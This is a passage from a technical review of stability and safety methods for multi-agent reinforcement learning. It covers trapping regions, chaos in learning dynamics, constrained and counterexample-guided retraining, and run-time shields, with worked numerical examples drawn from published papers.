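A generative adversarial network consists of two networks that train against each other. One produces fake data and the other learns to distinguish them from real data. Czechowski and Oliehoek use a toy version in which each network is a single number:

ψ(next) = ψ − r (4ψ³ + εθ)
θ(next) = θ − r (4θ³ − εψ)

The terms with ε make the pair circle around (0, 0), while the cubic terms pull it inward. Very close to zero, the cubic terms are negligible and each step lands slightly further out, so the pair never settles at the equilibrium and ends up circling it. No Lyapunov function can prove convergence here, but trapping regions are easy to find. With ε = 0.04, one such region is the square where both numbers lie between −0.2 and 0.2. At ψ = 0.2, the cubic term pulls inward by 0.032 and the other term pushes outward by at most 0.008, so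 learning stays in the square. The square is much larger than the region where learning ends up, since the final cycle has a radius of only about 0.016 at a learning rate of 1.

Their program checked such squares within seconds. It accepted the square from −0.1 to 0.1 for ε up to 0.04 and rejected it at 0.05. But at exactly 0.04, the pull and the push cancel in the corners, so the square doesn't meet the definition. The program's learning-rate limit in that case was 10⁻¹⁷, which suggests a rounding error.

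In another example, two companies adjust their output to raise their profits. The trapping region guarantees that neither stops producing. Such regions were easy to find as long as each company's output had little effect on the other's price. If the first company's price depended on its rival's output as strongly as on its own output, the region in the paper would fail the check.

The traffic example is closer to a real deployment. It uses the traffic simulator SUMO to model four intersections, each 200 metres from its nearest neighbours. Each intersection has a 60-second cycle and learns how many seconds of green to give one direction; the other direction gets the rest. Its reward depends only on the traffic waiting at its own lights. The engineers want every direction to get at least 20 seconds, so T is the set where all four settings lie between 20 and 40.

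Czechowski and Oliehoek sampled 125 points on each of the eight sides, and learning pointed inward at all 1,000. This took about half an hour on 32 processors, while simulating 500 steps of learning from a single start took about eight hours on one processor. They conclude that learning will never leave T. The result is good evidence for that conclusion under this pattern of traffic, but it isn't a proof, because the sample points were five seconds apart and nobody knows how quickly F can change between them in the simulator.

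The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With five points in each direction, eight intersections would need 1.25 million samples, or 26 days at the same speed, and ten would need more than two years. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest applying the method to large pre-trained networks in which only the last layer keeps learning. Even if that layer had only 20 weights, halving every direction once would split each of the 40 sides into more than half a million pieces.

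### Guarantees when learning never converges

A trapping region limits where learning can go, so the agents don't need supervision just because their strategies keep changing. Czechowski and Oliehoek point out that endless cycling can give the agents a better total payoff than an equilibrium. The guarantee doesn't cover performance inside the region, and it no longer holds if F changes, for example because a new agent arrives or traffic gets heavier. Noise in the learning updates can also push a parameter out of the region unless the noise is always weaker than the inward push.

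Even chaotic learning can stay within bounds, but the bounds may be too wide to be useful. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) studies a large population that keeps choosing between two options. The share x that picks one of them follows

x(next) = x / (x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − b)))

where b is the equilibrium share and a grows with the learning rate. When a is large enough, the share ends up in an interval that it never leaves. With a = 30 and b = 0.3, that interval runs from almost 0 to 0.99, so it rules out hardly anything.

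### Forcing the weights to stay in a safe region

An engineer who controls the agents' training can keep their weights within a chosen region. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, do this for a single agent. They start with a safe policy and a list of actions forbidden in each state. They compute a box around the trained weights within which the network's top choice is always an allowed action, by calculating the range of outputs the network can produce as its weights vary across the box. After every learning step, they move any weight that has left the box back to its edge.

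In two small grid worlds, the agent learned a new task and provably remained safe on the old one. The guarantee doesn't cover the new task. Agents trained with a standard method that only penalizes changes to important weights sometimes forgot the safe behaviour.

In a team, each agent could stay within its own box of policies, whatever the others learned. The engineer would still have to show that every combination of policies from those boxes is safe, and can't do so by listing forbidden actions for one agent. In the two-agent example, capping both gains at 0.19 is enough. If different companies run the agents, no single engineer can impose such caps. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that a road authority could instead check the companies' learning algorithms for a trapping region before approving them.

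### Measuring how training behaves

If the learning rule is too complicated for these proofs, a tester can run it many times and classify what happens. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* treats training as a set of coupled update rules with noise from exploration, the environment and the sampling of training data. It uses four tools:

- The stationary distribution shows where the parameters spend their time after an initial period. A small spread suggests a fixed point.
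- The largest Lyapunov exponent, here applied to parameters instead of joint states, shows whether similar training histories separate.
- A recurrence plot marks every pair of times at which the parameters were nearly the same. Regular diagonal lines indicate a cycle.
- The correlation dimension measures the shape that the parameters trace out. It is 0 for a point and 1 for a loop, and a fractional value above 1 is a sign of chaos.

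The experiments covered three-agent Simple Spread and four two-player games with a single decision per round. The agents learned separately, using Q-learning, policy gradients or deep Q-networks. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

| Game | Spread of parameters | Largest exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.102 | about 0 | 0.438 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.154 |
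| Stag Hunt | 0.553 | about 0 | 0.628 |
| Chicken | 0.118 | about 0 | 0.760 |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 | about 0 | 0.441 |

In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so each player keeps having a reason to change, and their strategies cycle.

The other rows are harder to interpret. Prisoner's Dilemma and Simple Spread have almost the same exponent and dimension, but the paper describes the first as a fixed point and the second as a noisy cycle. The paper also describes Matching Pennies as cycling, although its positive exponent would be evidence of chaos by the paper's own criteria. The measurements can show that two training set-ups behave differently, but they aren't a reliable way to identify the type of behaviour.

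They are more useful for comparing settings. In Matching Pennies with deep Q-networks, learning reached a fixed point when exploration eventually stopped, but cycled when 5% of actions remained random. At 40%, the recurrence plots showed the beginnings of chaos or almost pure noise, depending on how heavily the agents discounted future rewards. An engineer might leave some exploration on after release so that the agents can adapt, but this result suggests that it can keep their strategies from settling. The paper also proposes using the exponent to steer training towards stability, but doesn't test this.

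### A map over grid size and density

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examines which environments allow learning to settle at all. Agents on a square grid had to reach a single goal. The grids were 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells wide, and agents filled between 1/32 and 1/2 of the cells. The largest grid at the highest density was omitted because it required too much computation, which left 19 conditions with 50 training runs each. Teams ranged from 2 to 288 agents.

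The map combines two measurements. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal. The stability index is high when the errors in the agents' value estimates vary little during training. Small, sparse grids scored high on both. As the grids became larger or more crowded, they entered a fragile region where coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed, and beyond that region the agents jammed.

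Several features of the method make the boundaries less informative than they look. The thresholds for "high" are the 60th percentiles of the same 19 results, so about eight conditions will normally count as high on each measure even if every team does badly. The paper defines the fragile region as the conditions close to both thresholds, so a map that runs from good results to bad ones will tend to show such a band between them. The stability index comes from training, when agents still took random actions, while the success rate comes from tests without random actions, so a condition can combine unstable training with a good final policy. An appendix also reports that the errors varied more on small grids, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that small grids were the stable ones.

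The success rate also becomes a stricter measure as the team grows, because every agent must reach the goal for an episode to count as a success. If each agent independently reached the goal 99% of the time, a team of two would succeed in 98% of episodes and a team of 256 in only 8%. This may explain some of the collapse at high density.

All agents shared one network, which received an identifier for each agent. When the experimenters removed the identifiers, the three regimes disappeared and success no longer depended on density. The paper concludes that small differences between agents cause kernel drift. This test used 25 runs per condition and only the two smaller grids. Removing the identifiers also takes away a way for agents to adopt different roles, which alone could explain the loss of coordination. Identical agents still change one another's environment whenever their shared policy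 changes.

The map supports the narrower conclusion that training results from a small, sparse team don't carry over to a large, crowded one. The agents shared a network and a store of experience, so the map is weaker evidence about separately owned agents that each learn alone.

### How common chaos is

Theory suggests that chaos should be common when many agents learn at once. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) found that two players who learn a game with many possible moves often never settle. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even with two moves each. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the work to more players, using games with random payoffs. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, learning settles only when

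(rate of forgetting) / (strength of response to past payoffs) > √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.65 for two players and 16.4 for 100, so players in large groups have to forget much faster or respond more weakly. In competitive games, the alternative is usually chaos. In cooperative games, learning instead settles at one of many equilibria, which is a milder problem for a team with a shared reward. Sanders and colleagues could simulate only two to five players, and the formula assumes that each player has a very large number of moves.

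It also assumes that every player affects every other. In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) argue that this is rarely true in practice and study Q-learning in random networks, where agents play only against their neighbours. They prove that learning converges if the exploration rate, which sets how randomly agents act, exceeds the network's largest eigenvalue (roughly the average number of neighbours) times a factor that depends on the game. In one of their games the factor is 0.2, so convergence is guaranteed above a rate of about 1.7 for 150 agents with seven or eight neighbours each, and above about 3.7 for 25 agents with 18 neighbours each. In their simulations, sparse networks of more than 150 agents also converged at rates below 2, whereas dense networks could fail to converge with as few as 25 agents.

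An engineer can therefore stabilize learning by limiting how many others each agent interacts with, for example by shortening the communication range of a robot swarm. More exploration also helps, but it moves the agents further from their best strategies. These results cover repeated games without a changing state, so they don't apply directly to vehicles or robots.

The newest theory concerns automated bidders, which many advertisers already use to adjust their bids toward a target return on spending. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues showed in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) that such bidders can cycle or have more than one stable outcome. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues proved in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) that they can also be chaotic. When bids change in steps, two bidders and two items are enough for chaos if the learning rate is large. When bids change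 continuously, chaos does not require a large learning rate, but the proof relies on a market built to imitate a chaotic electronic circuit. Neither result shows how often real auctions meet these conditions.

The closest experiments on commercial AI services use committees of language models. The models' weights are frozen, so any feedback passes through the messages kept in their memory. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, cutting that memory from 15 past arguments to three slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested. This resembles the theoretical result that players with long memories are the least likely to settle.

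Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaos in frontier AI systems in early 2025, and nobody seems to have measured it since in a live system whose agents keep learning. This is only weak evidence that chaos doesn't occur, because a tester has to restart the system from almost the same state to distinguish chaos from ordinary noise, and nobody can restart a live market. A developer with a simulator can run this test before release. The test should use the learning rate planned for deployment, since two bidders that settle at a low rate may become chaotic at a higher one.

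## Retraining the policy so that it stays out of the region

An engineer who has found an unstable region can retrain the policy, or keep it and add a filter that replaces dangerous actions at run time. A filter doesn't need access to the policy's weights, so it also works for an agent from another company. But building one for several agents takes expertise, and the filter has to run for as long as the agents do.

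Another problem with filters is that they typically pick the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed, without accounting for what happens later. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) shows an agent with a large obstacle between it and its goal. With a filter-based method, the agent stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, which is safe at every step. An agent trained to minimize its cost over the whole run went around the obstacle.

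Retraining therefore makes most sense when avoiding failure requires planning many steps ahead. It rarely comes with a guarantee, so an engineer may still want a filter to catch the failures that remain.

### Training on failures and penalizing them

The simplest repair is to start more training runs from the failing states. This helps if the policy failed because it had rarely encountered such states in training, but not if the reward doesn't penalize the failure. For example, if collisions don't reduce the agents' reward, more training won't teach them to avoid collisions.

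The engineer can then add a penalty for each failure, but its weight is hard to choose. Suppose a team of agents must cross a narrow corridor and can learn one of three policies. The collision rates are from training, when they act partly at random.

| Policy | Task cost | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| All cross at once | 4 | 20% |
| Cross one at a time | 6 | 1% |
| Stay put | 14 | 0% |

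Training minimizes the task cost plus w times the collision rate. If w is below about 10.5, crossing at once gives the lowest total, and the team collides in one of every five runs. If w is above 800, staying put gives the lowest total, and the team never does its job. The engineer doesn't know these limits in advance, and they differ from task to task.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, found the same pattern in simulation. A penalty weight of 0.02 generally gave low task costs but frequent violations, while a weight of 0.5 gave safer policies with high task costs. In one task, three agents had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. The team left one agent behind with the low weight and ignored the goals with the high weight.

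### Constraints with a cost budget

Instead of choosing a weight, the engineer can set a limit on failures:

maximize the expected reward, subject to expected safety cost ≤ d

The safety cost could be 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise, and d is the budget. Training then adjusts the weight, now called a Lagrange multiplier λ, after each round:

λ(next) = max(0, λ + η × (measured safety cost − d))

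With d = 0.02 and η = 100, a collision rate of 10% raises λ by 8, and a rate of zero lowers it by 2. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MAPPO-Lagrangian, a standard multi-agent algorithm that works this way and gives each agent its own multiplier.

A budget of 0.02 still allows a collision in one run out of 50. If d is set to zero, λ can rise but never fall, because the measured cost is never negative. A large λ makes each policy update large, and training becomes unstable. In their work on the epigraph form, Zhang and colleagues tried three values of η on one task with a zero budget. The lowest produced an unsafe policy, and the other two produced unstable training and high task costs. The official version of MAPPO-Lagrangian sets η to only 0.0000001, so λ stays close to its initial value and acts like a fixed penalty.

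### Counterexample-guided refinement

In *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023) repair a trained policy using failures found by a search. For each safety requirement, they score a run with a number φ, which is negative when the run violates the requirement. A requirement can concern one agent, a pair or the whole team. The search fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses it to look for the starting conditions with the lowest φ. It skips areas where it has already found failures, to find different ones.

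The repair has two stages:

1. Train a temporary policy on the failing starts only, with the usual reward plus a penalty for violations. Then move the original policy towards the temporary policy's actions, but only on runs where those actions do better than expected.
2. Treat any start that still fails as one with no safe route to the goal. Continue training from the last state before the violation, and from there on reward the agents only for staying safe.

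The penalty at step t is β(φ − t), and it has to outweigh the reward at that step. If φ = −0.5 for a violation at step 4 and the reward there is 10, β must exceed 10/4.5, or about 2.2. Gangopadhyay and colleagues argue that every update makes the policy safer if β is large enough, but their proof covers only the failing runs, so it doesn't rule out new failures elsewhere.

The table adds up the failures for all the requirements in each task.

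| Task | Failures found | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two walkers carrying a package | 156 | 8 | 0 |
| Platoon of three cars | 96 | 5 | 0 |
| Robotic ant with a separate agent for each leg | 185 | 32 | 10 |

The ten remaining failures began in states from which the ant could not recover. For comparison, Gangopadhyay and colleagues also trained a policy from scratch with the known failures and a penalty without the weight β. This took the longest and corrected the fewest failures.

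Retraining can reduce reward. If the original policy was optimal, each corrected run earns the same reward or less. In one corrected run, the walkers stood still and balanced the package instead of carrying it further. Violations therefore fell partly because the agents gave up the task where they had found no safe way to do it.

A new 200-run search found no failures in the repaired walkers. Because the search chose its own starting points, this result doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate.

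### A penalty on the Lyapunov exponent

An engineer can also penalize sensitivity to small disturbances, without waiting for a failure. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault do this for single agents trained with Dreamer V3. This algorithm learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on futures that the model generates. They generate three futures from the same state and add a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

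sum over the next 15 steps of [variance of the predicted states + variance of the model's internal memory]

The term is large when the three futures spread apart, so training favours policies that keep them together.

| Task | Exponent without the penalty | Exponent with the penalty | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | +1% |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | −1% |
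| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | +11% |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | −1% |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 0% |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | +8% |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | −8% |

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks, but it became negative only in Pointmass. In Walker Stand, a small disturbance now doubles in about 11 steps instead of four.

Young and Pugeault then added random noise to the observations in six of the tasks. The penalty significantly improved the reward under noise in four of them, but not in Walker Stand or Cheetah Run. The exponent had fallen most in Walker Stand, and it had risen in Cartpole Swingup, where the policy handled noise better. A lower exponent is therefore a poor predictor of robustness to noise, at least with only three training runs per task. A team of agents would also need a model that predicts how its members react to one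 another, and these experiments didn't test such a model.

### DGPPO: learning a barrier function with the policy

The paper with the obstacle example introduces DGPPO, which trains a team's policy together with a barrier function. One can think of this function as a safety margin m that must not shrink too quickly:

m(next) ≥ 0.7 m

An agent may use up at most 30% of its remaining margin in each step. A margin of 1 can fall to 0.7 after one step and 0.49 after two, but never below zero. The rule makes an agent slow down before it reaches the edge of the safe set.

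To learn the margin, DGPPO runs the current policy without random actions and records how close each agent comes to a violation during the rest of the run. A network learns to predict this closest approach from what the agent observes. An exact prediction satisfies the rule for that policy in every safe state, because the closest approach still to come can't get closer as the run goes on. When Zhang and colleagues used the current distance to a violation instead, the safety rate in one task fell by about 15%.

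The policy update improves task performance where the rule holds and only reduces the violation where it doesn't. This method has no multiplier that could grow out of control, but the extra runs double the amount of simulation.

The experiments used three agents in most tasks, and five or seven in one. DGPPO kept close to 100% of agents safe and had the lowest task cost among the methods that were about as safe. It used the same settings for every task, whereas the best penalty weight varied between tasks.

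### Def-MARL: a limit on the task cost

Def-MARL, the epigraph method, allows no violations and avoids the growing multiplier. It sets a limit z on the task cost and trains the policy to minimize

max(worst safety violation, task cost − z)

If a policy can bring this to zero or below, that policy is safe and its cost is at most z. The method then searches for the smallest z for which such a policy exists. In the corridor example, suppose crossing one at a time causes no collisions once the agents stop acting at random. Then no safe policy exists at z = 5, and at z = 6 the method selects crossing one at a time. A much larger z would also allow the team to stay put.

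The policy takes the limit z as an input, so one training run covers many limits. During operation, each agent finds the smallest z for which it predicts no violation. In theory, agents in contact should share their values and all use the largest. In tests with three agents, skipping this exchange changed the safety rate by at most 1.1 percentage points.

Without the exchange, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe in six navigation tasks, at task costs from 0.117 to 0.324. In the task where agents form a line, the engineer could raise the safety rate from 93.4% to 100% by requiring a larger buffer, but this increased the task cost from 0.102 to 0.127. The engineer can adjust this trade-off between safety and performance without retraining.

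Zhang and colleagues also flew the policy on small drones. Three drones passed through a corridor and covered their goals in all 16 trials, and seven drones did so in all nine trials. A conventional central planner with assigned goals succeeded in 14 of 16 trials. With 16 successes in 16 trials, the policy's failure rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

For both methods, the policy was trained with eight agents and tested on larger teams at the same density. The last two columns give the share of unsafe agents multiplied by the size of the team. The two simulators differ, so the results don't show which method is better.

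| Agents | Safe, DGPPO | Safe, Def-MARL | Unsafe agents per run, DGPPO | Unsafe agents per run, Def-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.7% | 99.8% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 128 | 98.2% | 99.6% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 512 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 7.7 | 2.6 |

The safety rate hardly changes with team size, but on average several agents are still unsafe in a run with 512. DGPPO's task cost was 9% higher with 512 agents than with eight. It also fails at densities much higher than those in training. Neither method has a guarantee for the networks it learns, because the theory assumes that those networks satisfy the required conditions exactly. Verifying a certificate afterwards would be a separate step.

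### Later methods

In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, Wang, Shu and colleagues argue that DGPPO becomes too cautious in crowded spaces and that Def-MARL can cause deadlocks or collisions there. Their method calculates the weight on safety from each agent's surroundings. The weight is zero while the action that leads to the goal is safe, and otherwise just large enough to make the action safe. Calculating it requires the equations of motion. After training on eight agents, their policy outperformed a filter-based method with 256 and 1,024 agents. They didn't test it against DGPPO or Def-MARL, so their results don't show whether their criticism of those methods is right.

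*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) compares its method with DGPPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. It reports that the method performs better than both and behaves safely even early in training.

Constraints shared by the whole team are still difficult to satisfy. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides the cost of a violation unequally among the agents. In one task, a team had to move a package to a goal without touching an obstacle. It succeeded in 35.6% of runs with one obstacle, 16.2% with two and 3.5% with three. These were the best results of any method tested.

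### Why every retrained policy needs a new map

Retraining can change a policy in states where it worked well. If the agents share a network, correcting one agent also changes the others. Even a correction to a single action can cause a new failure. Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe two agents on a grid, one of which is about to step onto a burning tile. If it moves up instead, it avoids the fire but collides with the other agent. To avoid both, it has to wait one step and then move up.

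Retraining can also move a whole unstable region instead of removing it. Suppose a search in the two-agent example found the failures at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and retraining on them changed the outer gain from 0.3 to −0.3. From (2, 2), the pair now goes to (1, 1) and settles. But from (2, −2), where it used to settle, it goes to (2.2, −2.2) and diverges. The new unstable region is a mirror image of the old one, so about 41% of starts still fail. A tester who reran only the two known failures would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

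After retraining, the tester has to search the whole operating range again with at least as many runs as before, since a weaker search would find fewer failures even if the policy had not improved. Keeping some of the known failures out of retraining lets the tester use them to check whether the repair extends to similar cases. Any estimate of the failure rate needs new random starts.

An old Lyapunov function can serve as a first guess for the new policy, but the verifier has to check it again. If the team has a separate small-gain condition for each agent, only the conditions that involve a changed policy need checking. If the agents share one network, all the conditions need checking.

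## Blocking unsafe joint actions at run time

A shield is a filter that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. The engineer can usually keep the same shield when a policy is retrained or keeps learning. But the agents have to be tested again with the shield in place, because blocking an action can leave them stuck or put them in situations they never met in training.

### What a shield needs

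A shield needs a set of safe joint states and a model that predicts where each joint action leads. Every state in the set must have at least one joint action that keeps the system in the set. The set of all collision-free states doesn't meet this condition, because it includes states where a collision is unavoidable, such as when two cars are a metre apart and driving towards each other at full speed.

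In the two-agent example, a central shield could require the larger deviation to fall by at least 5% at every step. Some action always meets this requirement, because both deviations shrink by 20% if the agents do nothing. At (2, 2) the policies propose actions of 0.6, which would take the pair to (2.2, 2.2). The shield cuts both actions to 0.3, and the pair moves to (1.9, 1.9). At (2, −2) the proposed actions take the pair to (1, −1), so the shield doesn't change them. From (1.4, 0) the shield doesn't intervene until the third step, when it cuts agent 1's action from 0.20 to 0.15. This single correction takes the pair into the stable square. Without the shield, the pair crosses the collision limit at step 12.

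The central rule needs both deviations as input. A local rule could instead limit each agent's action to 0.15 times its own deviation. Each deviation then falls by at least 5% a step whatever the other agent does, and the agents don't have to communicate. But the local rule also halves the harmless actions at (2, −2), so the pair moves only to (1.3, −1.3).

Shields fall into three families, which differ mainly in what the engineer prepares before release.

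| Family | Prepared before release | Done at each step | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite model and logical rule | The risk of every action in every state | Look up the allowed actions | Few enough joint states |
| Barrier function | A function that is positive in safe states | Compute the smallest correction to the actions | Equations of motion |
| Backup shield | A policy that brings the agents to a safe stop | Simulate one step, then the backup | A simulator and a safe place to stop |

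### Shields computed from a finite model

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how their tool, TempestPy, computes a shield. The engineer supplies a model with a finite number of states, which includes only the features that matter for safety. The engineer also supplies a safety property in a formal logic, such as "no unsafe state within 15 steps". For each state s and action a, the tool then calculates

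risk(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of failure from s′)

Suppose an action leads with 90% probability to a state where the best policy fails 1% of the time, and otherwise to a state where it fails 30% of the time. The action's risk is 3.9%, so a shield with a threshold of 5% allows it. The tool computes and stores all these values once, then only looks them up at run time. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is too risky.

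This works well for small models, but four robots on a 10-by-10 grid already have 100 million joint positions. With five actions per robot, the tool would have to calculate more than 60 billion risks.

### Splitting a joint rule among the agents

A central shield must observe every agent and reach all of them in time. To avoid this requirement, engineers can give each agent its own shield, which allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other agents do. These local shields can also block safe joint actions, as Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) show in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. Each agent's shield has to forbid 1, because the other agent might also choose it. The team then cannot take (1, 0), even if that is the best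 joint action.

Their remedy is a contract, which consists of one promise from each agent. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1's shield can allow 1. Each agent relies on the others' promises, so the method has to check them all together:

1. Turn each promise into a monitor, a small machine that enters a bad state when the agent breaks the promise.
2. Combine the monitors with the model of the environment, and discard every combined state with a monitor in a bad state.
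3. In each remaining state, look for a list of actions for every agent such that all combinations of listed actions lead to remaining states. Discard the states without such lists, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Accept the contract if the promises together imply the safety rule and the starting state remains.

Adalat and colleagues prove that agents that choose independently from their lists never break the safety rule. The agents don't need to communicate at run time, provided each can work out its own list from what it observes. The guarantee about reward is weaker, because the best safe team behaviour remains possible only if at least one accepted contract allows it. During training, a selection algorithm tries the accepted contracts and favours those with the highest team reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so the safety proof covers every episode.

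In one of the six test tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to the goal. The safety rule requires the runner to have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary local shield has to allow for a holder stepping off its plate, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways and the runner can never cross. A contract commits the holders to staying on their plates, so the runner may go through.

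In three of the six tasks, the contracts could enforce the full safety rule, but no set of ordinary local shields could. In the other three, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using ordinary local shields and approached the reward of a shielded central controller.

The shield added little run time. With one of the two learning algorithms, training with contracts took 0.73 to 1.04 hours, at most about four minutes longer than training without a shield. These times exclude the search for contracts before training. For a platoon of cars, the search considered 12,001 candidates and accepted 22. The standard versions of the tasks had only two or three learning agents, and every extra agent multiplies the number of possible contracts.

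### Local shields for agents with a limited view

An agent that sees only its surroundings can't tell which joint state the team is in. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) starts with a global shield that tracks the joint states the team could be in. For each situation, the shield outputs a list of actions for every agent, and every combination of listed actions is safe. Each agent then runs a local version, which tracks all the situations that fit what the agent has seen so far and allows only actions on the agent's list in every one. The more situations the agent has to consider, the fewer actions remain, and sometimes none do.

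The local shield has a memory, which can compensate for an agent's limited observations. In one example, two agents observe nothing. The engineer specifies a sequence of joint positions that takes both to their targets, and each local shield counts the steps and allows only the next move. A shield that used only the current observation couldn't do this, because the observation never changes.

In more general tests, agents moved at random on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles. In the table, the "cautious" shield uses one rule for all situations, while the "permissive" shield has a separate branch for each combination of observations. "View" is the number of cells an agent can see in each direction.

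| Agents | View | Shield | Collision | No safe action | All reach targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 1 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

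Neither shield allowed a collision, but the cautious one prevented them mostly by making the agents stand still. With two agents and a view of one cell, the permissive shield more than tripled the rate at which random agents reached their targets, because collisions no longer ended their runs. With three agents, it ran out of safe actions in 41.4% of runs. Those runs count as collision-free, although a real robot would still have had to act with no safe action available.

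Yang and Yoshida also trained agents by Q-learning on a 3 by 3 grid. Penalizing collisions made them less frequent but did not eliminate them. Agents got the best results with the permissive shield, both when they trained with it and when the experimenters added it to a finished policy. Under the cautious shield, trained agents did only slightly better than random ones, because training can't make up for actions that the shield never allows.

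### Barrier functions as filters

Tables of risks don't suit vehicles and robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. For these, engineers can turn a barrier function h, described earlier as a proof of safety, into a filter. At every moment, the filter looks for the actions closest to the proposed ones that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α h

for some α > 0. This is the continuous-time form of DGPPO's rule that the safety margin must not shrink too quickly.

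Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a narrow corridor at 1 m/s each and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Let h be the gap minus 1 metre, and let α be 0.5 per second. When the gap is 3 metres, h is 2 metres, so the gap may shrink at no more than αh, or 1 m/s. At the proposed speeds it would shrink at 2 m/s, and the smallest correction slows each robot to 0.5 m/s. If only one robot has the filter and the other keeps going, the filtered robot has to stop at this distance and reverse as the gap gets smaller.

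Graph control barrier functions extend this approach to large teams. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, describe the team as a graph in which lines connect each agent to the agents and obstacles nearby. Every agent i has its own value h_i, which depends only on its neighbourhood, and the team is safe if every neighbourhood is safe. The condition for agent i is

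sum over i and its neighbours j of (slope of h_i with respect to x_j) × (rate of change of x_j) ≥ −α(h_i)

where α is now an increasing function instead of a fixed number. The neighbours' movements appear in the sum, so an agent can't always satisfy its own condition without their help. Agent 1's condition may involve agent 2, whose condition involves agent 3, and so on until one optimization problem covers the whole team. Bousias and colleagues consider it intractable to solve this problem online for a large swarm.

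They therefore solve the central problem only during training, when they train one network to imitate the corrected actions using local information and another to represent h. After release, each agent runs the policy on its own neighbourhood, so its workload depends on how many neighbours it has, not on the size of the swarm. They also build symmetries into the networks. If the scene turns by 90 degrees, for example, the actions turn with it, so the networks don't have to learn each orientation separately. Bousias and colleagues report that the method works on larger and denser swarms without retraining and outperformed earlier methods in simulated navigation.

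This scaling weakens the guarantee. Like the unverified certificates described earlier, the learned function is only a candidate until the engineer verifies it together with the policy.

### MAMPS: a backup for each agent

A backup shield simulates what would happen if the agents took the proposed actions for one step and then switched to a simple backup policy, such as braking as hard as possible. If the backup policy can still bring them to a safe stop, the shield allows the proposed actions. This method doesn't need a table or a barrier function.

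Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, present an early version for several learned agents. At every step, the method does the following:

1. Assume that every agent uses its learned policy, and simulate one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup for all agents and check which of them come to rest without a collision.
3. If all of them do, carry out the actions. Otherwise, switch the agents that failed the check to the backup for this step, and start again with the new combination.
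4. If the check still fails but every failing agent is already on the backup, switch all agents to the backup.

The repetition is necessary because one agent's braking can endanger another. In an example with three agents, the middle one has to brake to avoid an obstacle. The agent on the right would then hit the middle one, so it has to brake too. The agent on the left can carry on, whereas a shield that treated the team as a single system would have stopped all three.

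With ten agents, there are 1,024 ways to choose which ones brake. MAMPS checks at most 11 of these combinations, but it may make more agents brake than necessary.

The safety proof is by induction. If the current state passed the check at the previous step, the agents can all brake safely from it, so at least one acceptable joint action exists. Whichever joint action the method carries out leads to another state from which they can all brake safely. Agents that start at rest and apart therefore stay safe indefinitely.

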